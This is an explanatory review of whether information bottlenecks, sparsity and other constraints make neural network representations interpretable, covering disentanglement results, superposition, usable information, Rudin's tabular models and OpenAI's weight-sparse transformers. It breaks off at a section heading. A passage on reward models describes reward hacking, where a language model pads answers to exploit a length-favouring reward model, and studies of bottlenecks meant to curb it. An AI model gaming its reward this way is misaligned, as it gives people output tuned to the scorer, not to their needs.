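Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a form of the sceptics' argument in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If two or more independent factors generate the data, there are infinitely many reversible functions that mix the factors, so that changing any one factor changes every output, but leave the overall distribution unchanged. The mixed factors could therefore have generated the same data. A method that receives only the data cannot determine which set is the real one, and a code that separates one set must mix the other.

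Such a function is easy to construct. If size and brightness are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, we can convert each to the corresponding point on a bell curve, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. An image with size 0.9 and brightness 0.5 gets the new coordinates 0.82 and 0.82. Raising only the brightness to 0.9 changes them to 0.50 and 0.97. The new coordinates are also independent and evenly spread, so we cannot tell from their statistics that they are mixtures. This problem goes further than the one with whitening, where rotations were harmless only for Gaussian inputs.

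The theorem covers arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that it ignores any structure real data may have, and that some models may naturally settle on the right factors. To test whether they do, Locatello's group trained six methods, including the β-VAE, at six penalty strengths on seven sets of images, with 50 random starting points each, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement.

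On average, the method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random starting point. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. The researchers also looked for a way to pick out the good runs without labels but didn't find one. Settings that worked best on one set of images and one measure matched or beat a random choice only 55% of the time on a different set and measure.

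These results weaken the hope that applying a bit penalty will produce readable units. The researchers fixed the six strengths in advance, so a better-tuned method might have stood out more. Even so, someone without labels could not have known which of their 50 runs to trust. Higgins's group had treated weak labels and visual inspection as a convenience for tuning, but much of the method's success appears to depend on them.

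### The noise chose the axes

β-VAEs still separate properties more often than chance would allow. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, attribute this to a computational shortcut. They show that, in theory, the VAE objective has the same value however one rotates the code. But in practice nearly everyone gives each unit its own independent noise, because a full table of correlations between the units' noise takes a lot of computation, and with independent noise the objective's value does depend on the rotation.

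Suppose, for example, that the decoder needs an object's size precisely, with a noise variance of 0.1, and its brightness only roughly, with a noise variance of 0.5. If the code is scaled so that each unit's messages have a total variance of 1 (signal plus noise) and match the reference, the penalty equals the true information. This is ½ ln(1/noise variance) for each direction, which gives 1.15 nats for size and 0.35 for brightness, or 1.50 in total.

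When the code is rotated by 45 degrees, one unit carries (size + brightness)/√2 and the other (size − brightness)/√2. If the noise can rotate too, size keeps its noise variance of 0.1 and brightness its 0.5, and the code still uses 1.50 nats. This is no longer possible if each unit's noise has to be independent. A decoder recovers size by combining the two units equally, so the noise variance of its estimate is the average of the two units' variances. Keeping that average at 0.1 takes the fewest nats when both units have a variance of 0.1, which gives brightness the same precision as size whether or not the decoder needs it.

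| Code | Noise | Variance for size | Variance for brightness | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One property per unit | Independent in each unit | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | Free to rotate with the code | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | Independent in each unit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The sceptics' premise that mutual information doesn't change under relabelling holds in both the second and third rows. It doesn't matter in the third, because independent noise prevents the network from producing the exact relabelling. The network can produce only a substitute that carries more bits, so the penalty can distinguish it from the original.

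Rolínek and colleagues tested this by letting the noise rotate. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.33 to 0.12. An ordinary autoencoder, with no noise and no penalty, scored 0.09. On synthetic data with two factors and a linear structure, the β-VAE scored 0.99, while the version with rotating noise and the ordinary autoencoder both scored 0.71. Scores varied a lot between runs, but the pattern supports their explanation. It also supports the view that the penalty contributes, which sceptics tend to overlook. Independent noise makes the axes matter only because the penalty increases with precision.

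*On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (Kumar and Poole, 2020) describes a gap in this mechanism. If all the noise variances differ, the only rotations that require no extra information are those that reorder the units or flip their signs. If two variances are equal, any rotation between those two units also requires no extra information. In the example, if brightness had also needed a variance of 0.1, both arrangements would have required 2.30 nats.

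In the dSprites experiment by Burgess and colleagues, horizontal and vertical position always received equal shares of the bits, so this mechanism alone would not lead a β-VAE to encode "left–right" and "up–down" rather than the two diagonals. Kumar and Poole don't think their result conflicts with the unreliability that Locatello's group found, since the result applies only to models that have reached the best value of the objective, which many training runs may not do.

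A newer analysis also suggests that independent noise tends to separate factors but doesn't guarantee it. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) proves that a smooth generator separates independent factors under exactly two conditions: each unit moves the output at right angles to every other unit, and the size of its effect doesn't depend on the others. Independent noise encourages both conditions on average over the region each message covers, but doesn't enforce them at every point.

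The chosen axes also may not mean anything to a person. Independent noise favours directions that differ in how much they affect the rebuilt image. Size and rotation happen to differ in this way and to have names. In data where the named properties matter equally, or where the largest differences lie along directions nobody has named, the same mechanism would produce tidy units that people couldn't interpret.

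### A narrow layer can pack features together

Like adding noise, narrowing a layer squeezes its representation, and the toy networks built by Elhage and colleagues show that narrowing can make the representation less legible. Besides the five-feature pentagon, they trained a larger version that compressed 20 features of decreasing importance into five dimensions. A linear network kept the five most important features at right angles, however rare the features were. A network with one ReLU added at the output did the same when the features were always active, but it packed in more of them as they became rarer.

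For the linear network, the loss comes down to two competing terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

Here Wᵢ is the network's direction for feature i, and Iᵢ is the feature's importance. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second measures interference between features whose directions overlap, and in a linear network this interference always outweighs the benefit of representing an extra feature. With a ReLU, interference that pushes an absent feature's reading below zero does not add to the loss.

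The smallest case has two features and a single unit. Each feature is independently on with probability p and otherwise off. The network can reserve the unit for one feature and output the average for the other, which gives a mean squared error of p(1 − p). Or it can pack both features into the unit, storing one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. The output is then wrong only when both are on, since they cancel, and the error is 2p². Reserving the unit gives the lower error at p = 0.5 (0.25 against 0.50), but packing does at p = 0.1 (0.02 against 0.09). Packing is better whenever p is below 1/3, so in that range the network reduces its error by giving the unit two unrelated meanings.

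These networks have no noise, so their narrow layers limit width rather than bits in the strict sense. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a bit penalty causes packing, but it does undermine the looser idea that scarcity of any kind makes a model legible, at least when features are rare, as they probably are in language.

The same paper applies the relabelling argument to language models. If we multiply every word's vector by a reversible matrix M, and the weights that read those vectors by M⁻¹, the model behaves identically but each coordinate means something different. Elhage's group therefore don't expect individual coordinates to be meaningful in word vectors or in a transformer's main stream of activations. They expect meaningful coordinates only where something in the architecture "breaks the symmetry", such as a ReLU that acts on each unit separately. Even there, superposition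 can keep features from lining up with individual units.

### Language models may already compress well

If efficient compression were enough for legibility, the most efficiently compressed models should be among the easiest to read. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check of this. It measures how much the activations of language models reveal about the preceding text and about the text that follows. An optimal compressor would keep only information about the past that helps to predict the future, so the ratio of the two quantities would approach 1.

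The study followed OLMo2, a family of open language models with public snapshots from throughout training. In the 7-billion-parameter version, information about the following text rose quickly at first. Then, over most of the rest of training, the model lost information about its input and moved towards the optimum. The 32-billion-parameter version did much the same, but the 1-billion-parameter version never got close. Finished models from several other families also clustered near the optimum. Across 47 models, those with a ratio closer to 1 tended to score better on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

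These models are still hard to read, which is why researchers train sparse autoencoders on them. If the measurements are right, training can bring a model close to optimal compression without making its units legible, as we would expect from the relabelling argument.

The measurements are less direct than the word "optimal" suggests. The researchers scale each activation vector to length one, record how closely it points towards each of 100 random directions, and compute entropies from coarse versions of those readings. Strictly speaking, a layer without noise loses information only if two inputs produce identical activations, so the decline during training is in the information visible at this coarse resolution. Most of the estimates concern single tokens or short runs of them. Conklin and colleagues couldn't compute the true optimum because the calculation broke down for vocabularies of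 more than about 50,000 tokens, so they assumed that it follows a straight line, with one bit about the future for each bit about the past.

The use of random directions also illustrates the objection. They are spread evenly over a sphere, so rotating all of a layer's activations doesn't change the expected score. A model with one feature per neuron would get the same expected score as a rotated copy with no readable neurons. This isn't a problem for Conklin's group, who want to understand a model as a whole and doubt that studying its parts is the right approach. But for the same reason, their evidence can't support compression as a way to get readable units.

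It also doesn't count heavily against bit limits as a training method, because nobody imposed a limit on these models. They compressed during ordinary training, which included nothing to make the compressed code line up with their units.

### What the successful methods add

Defenders of constraints can accept all of this and reply that nobody relies on a bit count alone. Each method that has produced readable parts also includes something that rules out most relabellings.

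| Method | What breaks the symmetry | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed bottleneck | A separate channel for each input feature | How the network combines the messages |
| β-VAE | Independent noise in each unit | Rotations between units that need equal precision |
| Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders | A cost or cap on active units | Whether features that occur together share a unit |
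| Low-energy codes | Activity that can't go below zero | Rotations, if positive and negative values have separate units |
| Concept bottleneck | Human labels for each unit | What else a unit's exact value carries |

The reply is right, and it changes what one should expect from a bit limit. The symmetry-breaking ingredient determines which codes are possible or incur a low penalty, and a penalty on information can then select among them. Both parts matter in the distributed bottleneck and the β-VAE. Without a penalty, the separate channels would pass on every detail, and the ordinary autoencoder in the experiment by Rolínek's group, which has neither noise nor a penalty, shows little alignment. The last three methods in the table don't limit bits in the strict sense, so any legibility they achieve isn't evidence for information constraints.

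The reply also has a weakness, because every ingredient in the table is an assumption about the data: that the input features already have meanings, that the important properties differ in how much precision they need, that causes are rare, or that people have the right concepts. Locatello and colleagues argue that separating factors without supervision requires assumptions about both the method and the data, and that researchers should state them openly. When an assumption fails, the constraint still produces a code that meets the limit, so the failure cannot be detected from the bit count.

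### Information that a particular reader can use

One could instead change the measure so that a scrambled code scores lower than a clear one. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of intercepted messages in an enemy's cipher. By Shannon's definition, these messages reveal the enemy's plans almost completely because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even though they reveal next to nothing to anyone else.

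The repair is to name the reader. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to use, and let f[z](y) be the probability that a rule f gives to the answer y after seeing the message z. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is

H_V(Y|Z) = the lowest average of −log f[z](y) that any f in V achieves

The usable information is how much the message reduces that uncertainty:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

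where H_V(Y) is the reader's uncertainty without any message. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with fixed Gaussian noise, it is the variance that a linear regression explains, up to a constant factor. Unlike mutual information, it can increase through computation, since decrypting a message makes it more useful to a limited reader. It is also easier to estimate from samples, provided that V isn't too rich.

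Usable information penalises some scrambled codes. Suppose that "rush hour" and "weekend" are independent and each true half the time. A clear code has one unit for each. In a scrambled code, one unit reports "weekend" and the other reports whether exactly one of the two is true. Both codes carry a full bit about rush hour, but a reader who can only add up weighted units and convert the total into a probability gets one bit from the clear code and zero from the scrambled one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can hold a lot of information about something in a form too nonlinear for a linear reader to use.

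However, a linear reader cannot detect rotations, which were the subject of the dispute over the β-VAE. In the rotated code for size and brightness, a linear reader recovers size by adding the two units, so the linearly usable information is the same as before. A reader limited to one unit at a time can detect the difference. If there is no noise and size and brightness vary equally, one unit of the original code explains all the variance in size, while either unit of the rotated code explains half.

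So the measure favours legible codes only if an idea of legibility is built into V. Under a linear V, a rotated code counts as perfectly clear. A single-unit V would undervalue a code whose units a person can easily read in pairs. Nobody knows which V matches what a person can follow, and the answer presumably differs between a newcomer and someone who has studied the model for a month. The measure also requires naming Y in advance, which is awkward when the aim is to discover what a model represents. Even if a reader can predict the weather from a unit, the model may not use that unit in its forecast.

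Usable information still improves on counting bits, because it makes the assumption about the reader explicit and testable. Xu and colleagues tested it on tasks such as reconstructing networks of interacting genes, where the reader is another program. Testing it for legibility would mean checking whether people predict a model's behaviour more accurately from codes that score higher under a given V.

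*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also assumes an observer with limited computing power. It measures the structure that this observer can learn from data, separately from the part that will always look random to it, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator. The paper offers this measure as a guide to choosing training data. Structure that a large network can learn may be far too complex for a person to understand, so a high score wouldn't mean that a representation is legible either.

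## When a limit on information costs nothing

A limit on information reduces accuracy only if it removes something the model needs. Most inputs contain far more information than any one task requires, so a model can often lose many bits before its predictions get worse. The number depends on the target, so a limit that has no effect on accuracy for one target can reduce it a lot for another.

### The shape of the trade-off

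Picture a graph. The horizontal axis is the number of bits a message may carry about the input, and the vertical axis is the most information about the target that such a message can provide. The height of the curve at r bits is

F(r) = the largest I(Z;Y) among messages with I(X;Z) ≤ r

The curve F(r) has two upper bounds. A message computed from the input can't carry more information about the target than about the input, so F(r) is at most r. The message's information about the target also can't exceed the target's entropy, so F(r) is at most H(Y).

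When the input fully determines the target, the curve rises by one bit for each bit the message carries about the input, until it reaches the target's entropy and goes flat. Suppose the input is ten fair coin tosses and the target is whether the number of heads is even. The input has 10 bits of entropy and the target has 1. A message that gives only the answer carries 1 bit about the input, so the other nine bits can be removed without losing any information about the target. Removing another tenth of a bit then loses a tenth of a bit about the target, which is the highest possible rate of loss.

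When the target is partly random, the curve can bend gradually instead of having a corner. It always bends gradually if every target value is possible for every input. This is roughly true of language, since almost any word could come next. Two different passages rarely lead to exactly the same next-word probabilities, so hardly any bits about a passage can be discarded without making predictions worse, although many can be discarded with almost no loss.

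### Why raising the penalty skips most of the curve

Researchers usually explore this curve by raising β, the penalty per bit. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that this fails when the input determines the label. In the coin example, a message on the sloping part of the curve carries r bits about both the input and the target, so it scores βr − r. As in the rush-hour example, the full answer is therefore best for any β below 1 and the empty message for any β above 1, so raising β skips the messages in between.

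The proposed repair is to square the charge and minimise

β I(X;Z)² − I(Z;Y)

On the slope this is βr² − r, which is lowest at r = 1/(2β). Setting β to 1 now gives half a bit, and setting it to 2 gives a quarter of a bit.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested both the ordinary and squared objectives on handwritten digits. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of message: an uncompressed one of about 11.5 bits, one that gave just the digit (3.3 bits), and an empty one. The network collapsed to the empty message at a β of about 0.45, well below the theoretical value of 1, so the theory predicts the pattern better than it predicts the threshold. The squared objective also produced messages that sorted the digits into six groups or three.

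So if accuracy stays flat as β rises and then suddenly collapses, the sweep may have skipped all the limits that would have reduced accuracy moderately. The flat stretch doesn't show that every limit short of the collapse preserves accuracy.

The intermediate messages can also be uninformative to a person. In the coin example, one optimal half-bit message gives the answer half the time and is otherwise blank, while another always gives an answer but is wrong 11% of the time. Both are at the same point on the curve, but someone who receives the first kind and guesses when it is blank will be wrong 25% of the time. In one run with three groups of digits, the network gave 1 and 7 a group each and put the other eight together, while other runs grouped the digits differently. There are 45 ways to single out two digits, all about equally good by this measure, and none is an obvious category.

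These problems persist in weaker form when the input almost determines the label, as it does in most image classification.

### Rare facts go first

In language models, average loss also gives very little weight to rare knowledge. Suppose a fact matters once in 100,000 tokens and saves 3 bits of loss when it does. Losing it would raise the average loss by only 0.00003 bits per token, but the right word would be one-eighth as likely when the fact was needed. The model's probability of a correct answer might then fall from 80% to 10%. Losing a thousand such facts would raise the average loss by 0.03 bits per token, a 1% increase for a model whose loss is 3 bits per token.

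A penalty on bits would remove a rarely used fact first because, as the fact becomes rarer, its value per token falls faster than the number of bits per token needed to signal it. Low value alone wouldn't explain this, since a rarely used fact also takes few bits per token to signal. Suppose the fact is stored in the weights, and a layer's message has to signal only whether the current passage calls for it. If the passage calls for it with probability p, the signal carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

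| How often the fact matters | Loss saved per token (bits) | Size of the signal (bits per token) | β above which the signal isn't worth sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 10 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 1 token in 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.26 |
| 1 token in 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00018 | 0.17 |

As β rises, the rarest fact goes first, even though all three are equally useful when they come up.

A limit on width has a similar effect. In a toy experiment, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compressed 32 features into eight dimensions, with each feature counting for 10% less in the loss than the one before. The network represented the first 22 well and dropped the last ten, rather than representing all 32 slightly worse. Each dropped feature had less than a tenth of the first one's weight. To find out what capability a limit has removed, researchers therefore have to test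 rare knowledge separately.

### When fewer bits improve accuracy

The curve describes the best possible messages for a known distribution. Real models learn from a finite sample, and some of the patterns they learn hold only in that sample, so discarding bits can improve their predictions on new data.

In 2016, the digit classifier built by Alemi and colleagues had an error rate of 1.13% with a variational bottleneck and 1.38% without it. On the standard test of 10,000 images, that is 25 fewer mistakes. The best results came when the bottleneck passed roughly 10 to 100 bits of information.

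The larger test used ImageNet, about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With the penalty, the model was 80.12% accurate and passed about 45 bits per image. Without the penalty (β = 0), it was 78.87% accurate and passed more than 10,000 bits, and a version without noise was 78.75% accurate. All three used features from a trained network that was 80.4% accurate on its own, so the penalty recovered most of the accuracy lost by adding layers but did not improve on the original network. The result is still good evidence that a classifier needs very few bits per image, which is plausible because naming one of 1,000 classes takes only about 10.

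*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) had gone further and argued that compression is necessary for a network to generalise. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a weaker claim. With n training examples, the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

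√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder; training data) + 1) / n)

The first term, I(X;Z|Y), is the information the message carries about the input beyond what it reveals about the target. In the coin example, this is the nine free bits. The second term measures how much the encoder itself depends on the particular training examples. It is needed because an encoder could memorise the answer to every training example and send it as a one-bit message, which would be perfectly compressed but useless on new inputs.

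So compression is one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one. Across 540 image classifiers trained without a bottleneck, excess information alone correlated with the gap in loss at 0.71, and the two terms together correlated with it at 0.85. Both figures use the layer with the lowest value. By rank correlation, the best measure of excess information did almost as well as the combination.

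Fischer and Alemi had earlier penalised the excess bits directly, in *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020). They trained 25 classifiers, each with a different penalty strength, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The successful ones were 93.9% to 95.1% accurate, compared with 94.4% for the same network without a bottleneck. The eight under the tightest limits did no better than chance. Larger networks could train under tighter limits, so these failures don't show that the task itself needed more bits.

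A tighter limit also seemed to help with degraded photographs, such as blurred or noisy ones, where a relative error score fell from 61.2 under a loose limit to 52.0 under a tight one. However, the paper reports elsewhere that training failed at the setting it lists for the tight model, so this comparison is uncertain.

### Robustness that came from a weak test

In early tests, a bottleneck made classifiers less vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Alemi's group tried to make ImageNet models classify altered images as a soccer ball. 13 of 30 attempts failed on the bottleneck model, while every attempt succeeded on the models without a bottleneck.

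Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues concluded in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) that such results had overstated the benefit. An attacker usually finds harmful changes by following the slope of the model's error. The bottleneck made this slope flat or misleading, so simple attacks missed harmful changes that still existed. One clue was that some digit classifiers stayed above 10% accuracy, the level expected from guessing, even when attacks could turn every image solid grey. A stronger attack with enough fresh starts reduced accuracy on digits to zero. On CIFAR-10, the best bottleneck model kept 15.8% accuracy under the strongest attacks, compared with zero for ordinary networks, but results varied widely between training runs.

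*Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) reports better robustness from a newer bottleneck, but the evidence is inconclusive because the tests again use images of digits and a one-step attack.

In a smaller experiment that matters more for interpretability, Korshunova and colleagues gave a classifier two input features. The sign of the first always revealed the label, and the sign of the second matched it 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would pass one bit, from the first feature, and ignore the second. The trained model used both, and a small change to the second could make it misclassify an input. Training with a bit penalty may not find a simple solution, even when one exists with no loss of accuracy.

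### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. If the reward model has learned to favour long answers, the language model may learn to pad its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, and some hope to prevent it by using an information bottleneck to remove cues such as length.

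In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) put a variational bottleneck inside the reward model so that it would keep only information relevant to human preference. GPT-4 compared language models before and after training against this reward model, and they consistently improved more than models trained against a standard one.

In *Compression at a Cost* (2026), Liu and Shukla studied what such a bottleneck removes. They trained reward models on safety-related preferences with penalties of different strengths, then used sparse autoencoders to compare features just before and just after the bottleneck. The features they classed as spurious disappeared completely, while features relevant to safety survived but weakened. On RewardBench, a general test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the standard models had a higher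 average score than the best bottleneck model. Liu and Shukla call this a "massive alignment tax" and describe the compressed models as specialised safety auditors.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns the language model that results from training, and the other concerns the reward model's own performance on a broad range of questions. The theory also suggests a reason for the loss. A bottleneck keeps information that predicts the labels it is trained on, which here concerned safety. Information about whether a piece of reasoning is correct may be unnecessary for predicting those labels but essential for a general test. But the evidence about features depends on sparse autoencoders, which can miss a feature that is still present.

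Removing spurious cues is also harder than it sounds. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer. Length therefore predicts preference, and it takes few bits to encode, so a tight bottleneck would favour keeping it unless the rest of the message already made it redundant. Researchers have tried the same kind of penalty in concept models, where the unwanted information is whatever a unit carries beyond its label.

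### The case against a trade-off on tables of data

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. She applies this mainly to structured data whose columns already have meanings. Her constraints limit a model's form, such as its number of rules, rather than its bits.

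Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate, from more than 130 factors, whether someone will be arrested again. She compares it with three rules found by machine learning, which predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from one Florida county, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

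In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where different algorithms were within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm could.

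Her explanation relies on the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose accuracy is close to the best. A finite dataset can't distinguish between many of them. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of about 70%, chance alone shifts measured accuracy by about 1.4 points. If the set is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably includes some that a simple model can approximate, so an accurate simple model probably exists. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this holds, based on the fraction of models in a family that are nearly as accurate as the best. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that people write training objectives as trade-offs and then wrongly assume the resulting models must show the same trade-offs.

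The argument is about whether a simple model exists, and finding one can be hard. Searching for the best short rule list is computationally difficult in general, although a specialised algorithm solved the Florida case in under a minute.

It also doesn't apply to every tabular dataset. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb: if very different algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. The bike-rental data fail this test, since additive models had more than twice the error of the best unrestricted model. Rudin could reply that an analyst would normally rework the columns, perhaps by adding one for "rush hour on a working day", and that comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out this step.

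### Images and language

Rudin is more cautious about images, where a short list of pixels would explain nothing. Her example is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adds up the similarities to reach a decision. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A person can follow the final sum, but a deep network still computes the similarities. This supports the claim that image recognition models can be made partly interpretable without losing accuracy, but it doesn't show that a fully readable model would be as accurate.

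For language, the rule of thumb suggests that a limit on information would reduce performance. Decision trees and counts of short word sequences predict the next word far worse than large neural networks do. Language models also learn from so much text that small differences in loss are measurable, which mostly removes the uncertainty that makes many models look equally good on a small table of data.

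Training runs with different random starting points can still produce many language models with nearly the same loss. But these are all large networks, and the Rashomon argument depends on some of them having simple approximations. That seems unlikely for a model that has to recall facts about thousands of people, since any accurate substitute would have to store those facts too. A large model may still be readable, and Rudin notes that a big logical model can give a short explanation for each prediction. But the existence of many equally good networks is no evidence that any of them has that form.

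## What language models pay when trained under a constraint

The most direct way to see how a constraint affects a language model is to impose it from the start of training. Two teams have done this in detail, with seemingly opposite results. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that models with most of their weights at zero need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones. In August 2026, the company Guide Labs reported that making its 8-billion-parameter model readable came with only a small, fixed penalty. These results can both be right because OpenAI removed most of a model's connections, while Guide Labs added a readable layer that lets the original information through.

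### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each position in the list is a channel. Attention layers copy information from one token to another, and MLP layers process each token separately. Both read from and write to the channels. Normally every neuron connects to every channel, but in the sparsest of these models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

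After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually reduces the proportion to its final value over the first half of training. Training still computes an update for every weight, so a weight set to zero can become nonzero again. The procedure also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network. Both constraints enforce sparsity rather than limit bits.

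To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code, such as closing a list with one bracket or two. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. The search learns an on-off switch for every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes a channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data, a method called mean ablation. The nodes left on form the circuit, which has to reach a loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights, or edges, between its nodes.

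At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Part of this difference comes from the counting method. Ten neurons that each read ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model, even if only a few of those edges matter. But the sparse model's circuits could still have been larger if they had needed many more neurons, and they didn't. Switching off only the circuit's nodes also badly damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network wasn't duplicating their function.

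Mean ablation is a fairly lenient test. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's activation with values it takes on other inputs. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass in early experiments.

### How one model closes a string

Python accepts single or double quotation marks around text, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit for matching them has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and a person can follow all of it.

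In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. When the string should close, a later attention head attends to the token where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value from it. The copied value makes a double mark more likely if it is positive and a single mark more likely if it is negative.

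The two neurons and the attention head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less optimistic about the circuit that counts nested brackets, in which six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network.

The bracket circuit is the better test of legibility because the team used their understanding of its units to predict a mistake that nobody had yet observed. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. In a simplified version, two open brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.01 among 200. The team therefore expected the model to mistake a very long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability make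 the same mistake.

The team read three circuits by hand, choosing them because they looked simple, and is less sure about harder behaviour. In more complex tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

### Wider models and the cost of zeros

Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. Gao and colleagues explain this by the number of bits needed to specify which weights are nonzero, which grows roughly as

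L₀ log N

where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number. Suppose a model has 10 million nonzero weights in a billion possible positions (invented figures). Listing the positions takes about 81 million bits, or 8 for each nonzero weight. With two billion positions it takes about 9 for each. The wider model can therefore choose among more wiring diagrams, although each of its neurons has fewer connections on average.

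These bits describe the wiring and not the input. The wider model becomes easier to read because its connections are more spread out.

More training data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The team also hasn't managed to scale the models past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar capability. Much of that compute goes into multiplying by zero. AI chips are fastest at multiplying whole blocks of numbers, and they can't skip a block that has only scattered zeros. An Nvidia H100 has other circuits that could skip the zeros, but they have about a sixteenth of the throughput, and the team found them faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Training also uses extra compute to calculate updates for all the weights and decide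 which ones to keep.

The penalty therefore includes both the capability a model loses by having few connections and the computation current hardware wastes on the missing ones. Better software could reduce the waste. But Gao and colleagues think that even specially designed chips couldn't make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, and they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for the same circuits in larger dense models.

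They have also tried to link the two kinds of model directly, by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

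### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests whether one explanation of a single weight holds across all the text a model normally handles.

The method sets a weight to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes rules for when the weight matters. For one weight, the affected tokens clustered around words for speech, such as "called" and "shouted". To test a rule, the method restores the weight only where the rule applies, which should recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and then only where it doesn't apply, which should recover at most 25%. A rule that covers more than half of all tokens fails automatically. The rule must also work on ten samples of text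 that weren't used to write it.

Under this test, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model. The study's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models. Those two models differ in size and training data as well as sparsity. A fairer comparison uses two models that Drori trained on simple stories in 2026, which have the same architecture but only one of which is sparse. The figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the other.

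This is good evidence that sparsity makes individual weights easier to explain, but about 17 out of 20 nonzero weights in the best model still had no reliable short rule. Although many of those weights barely affect the model's predictions, only about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had such a rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

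### Steerling-8B's concept module

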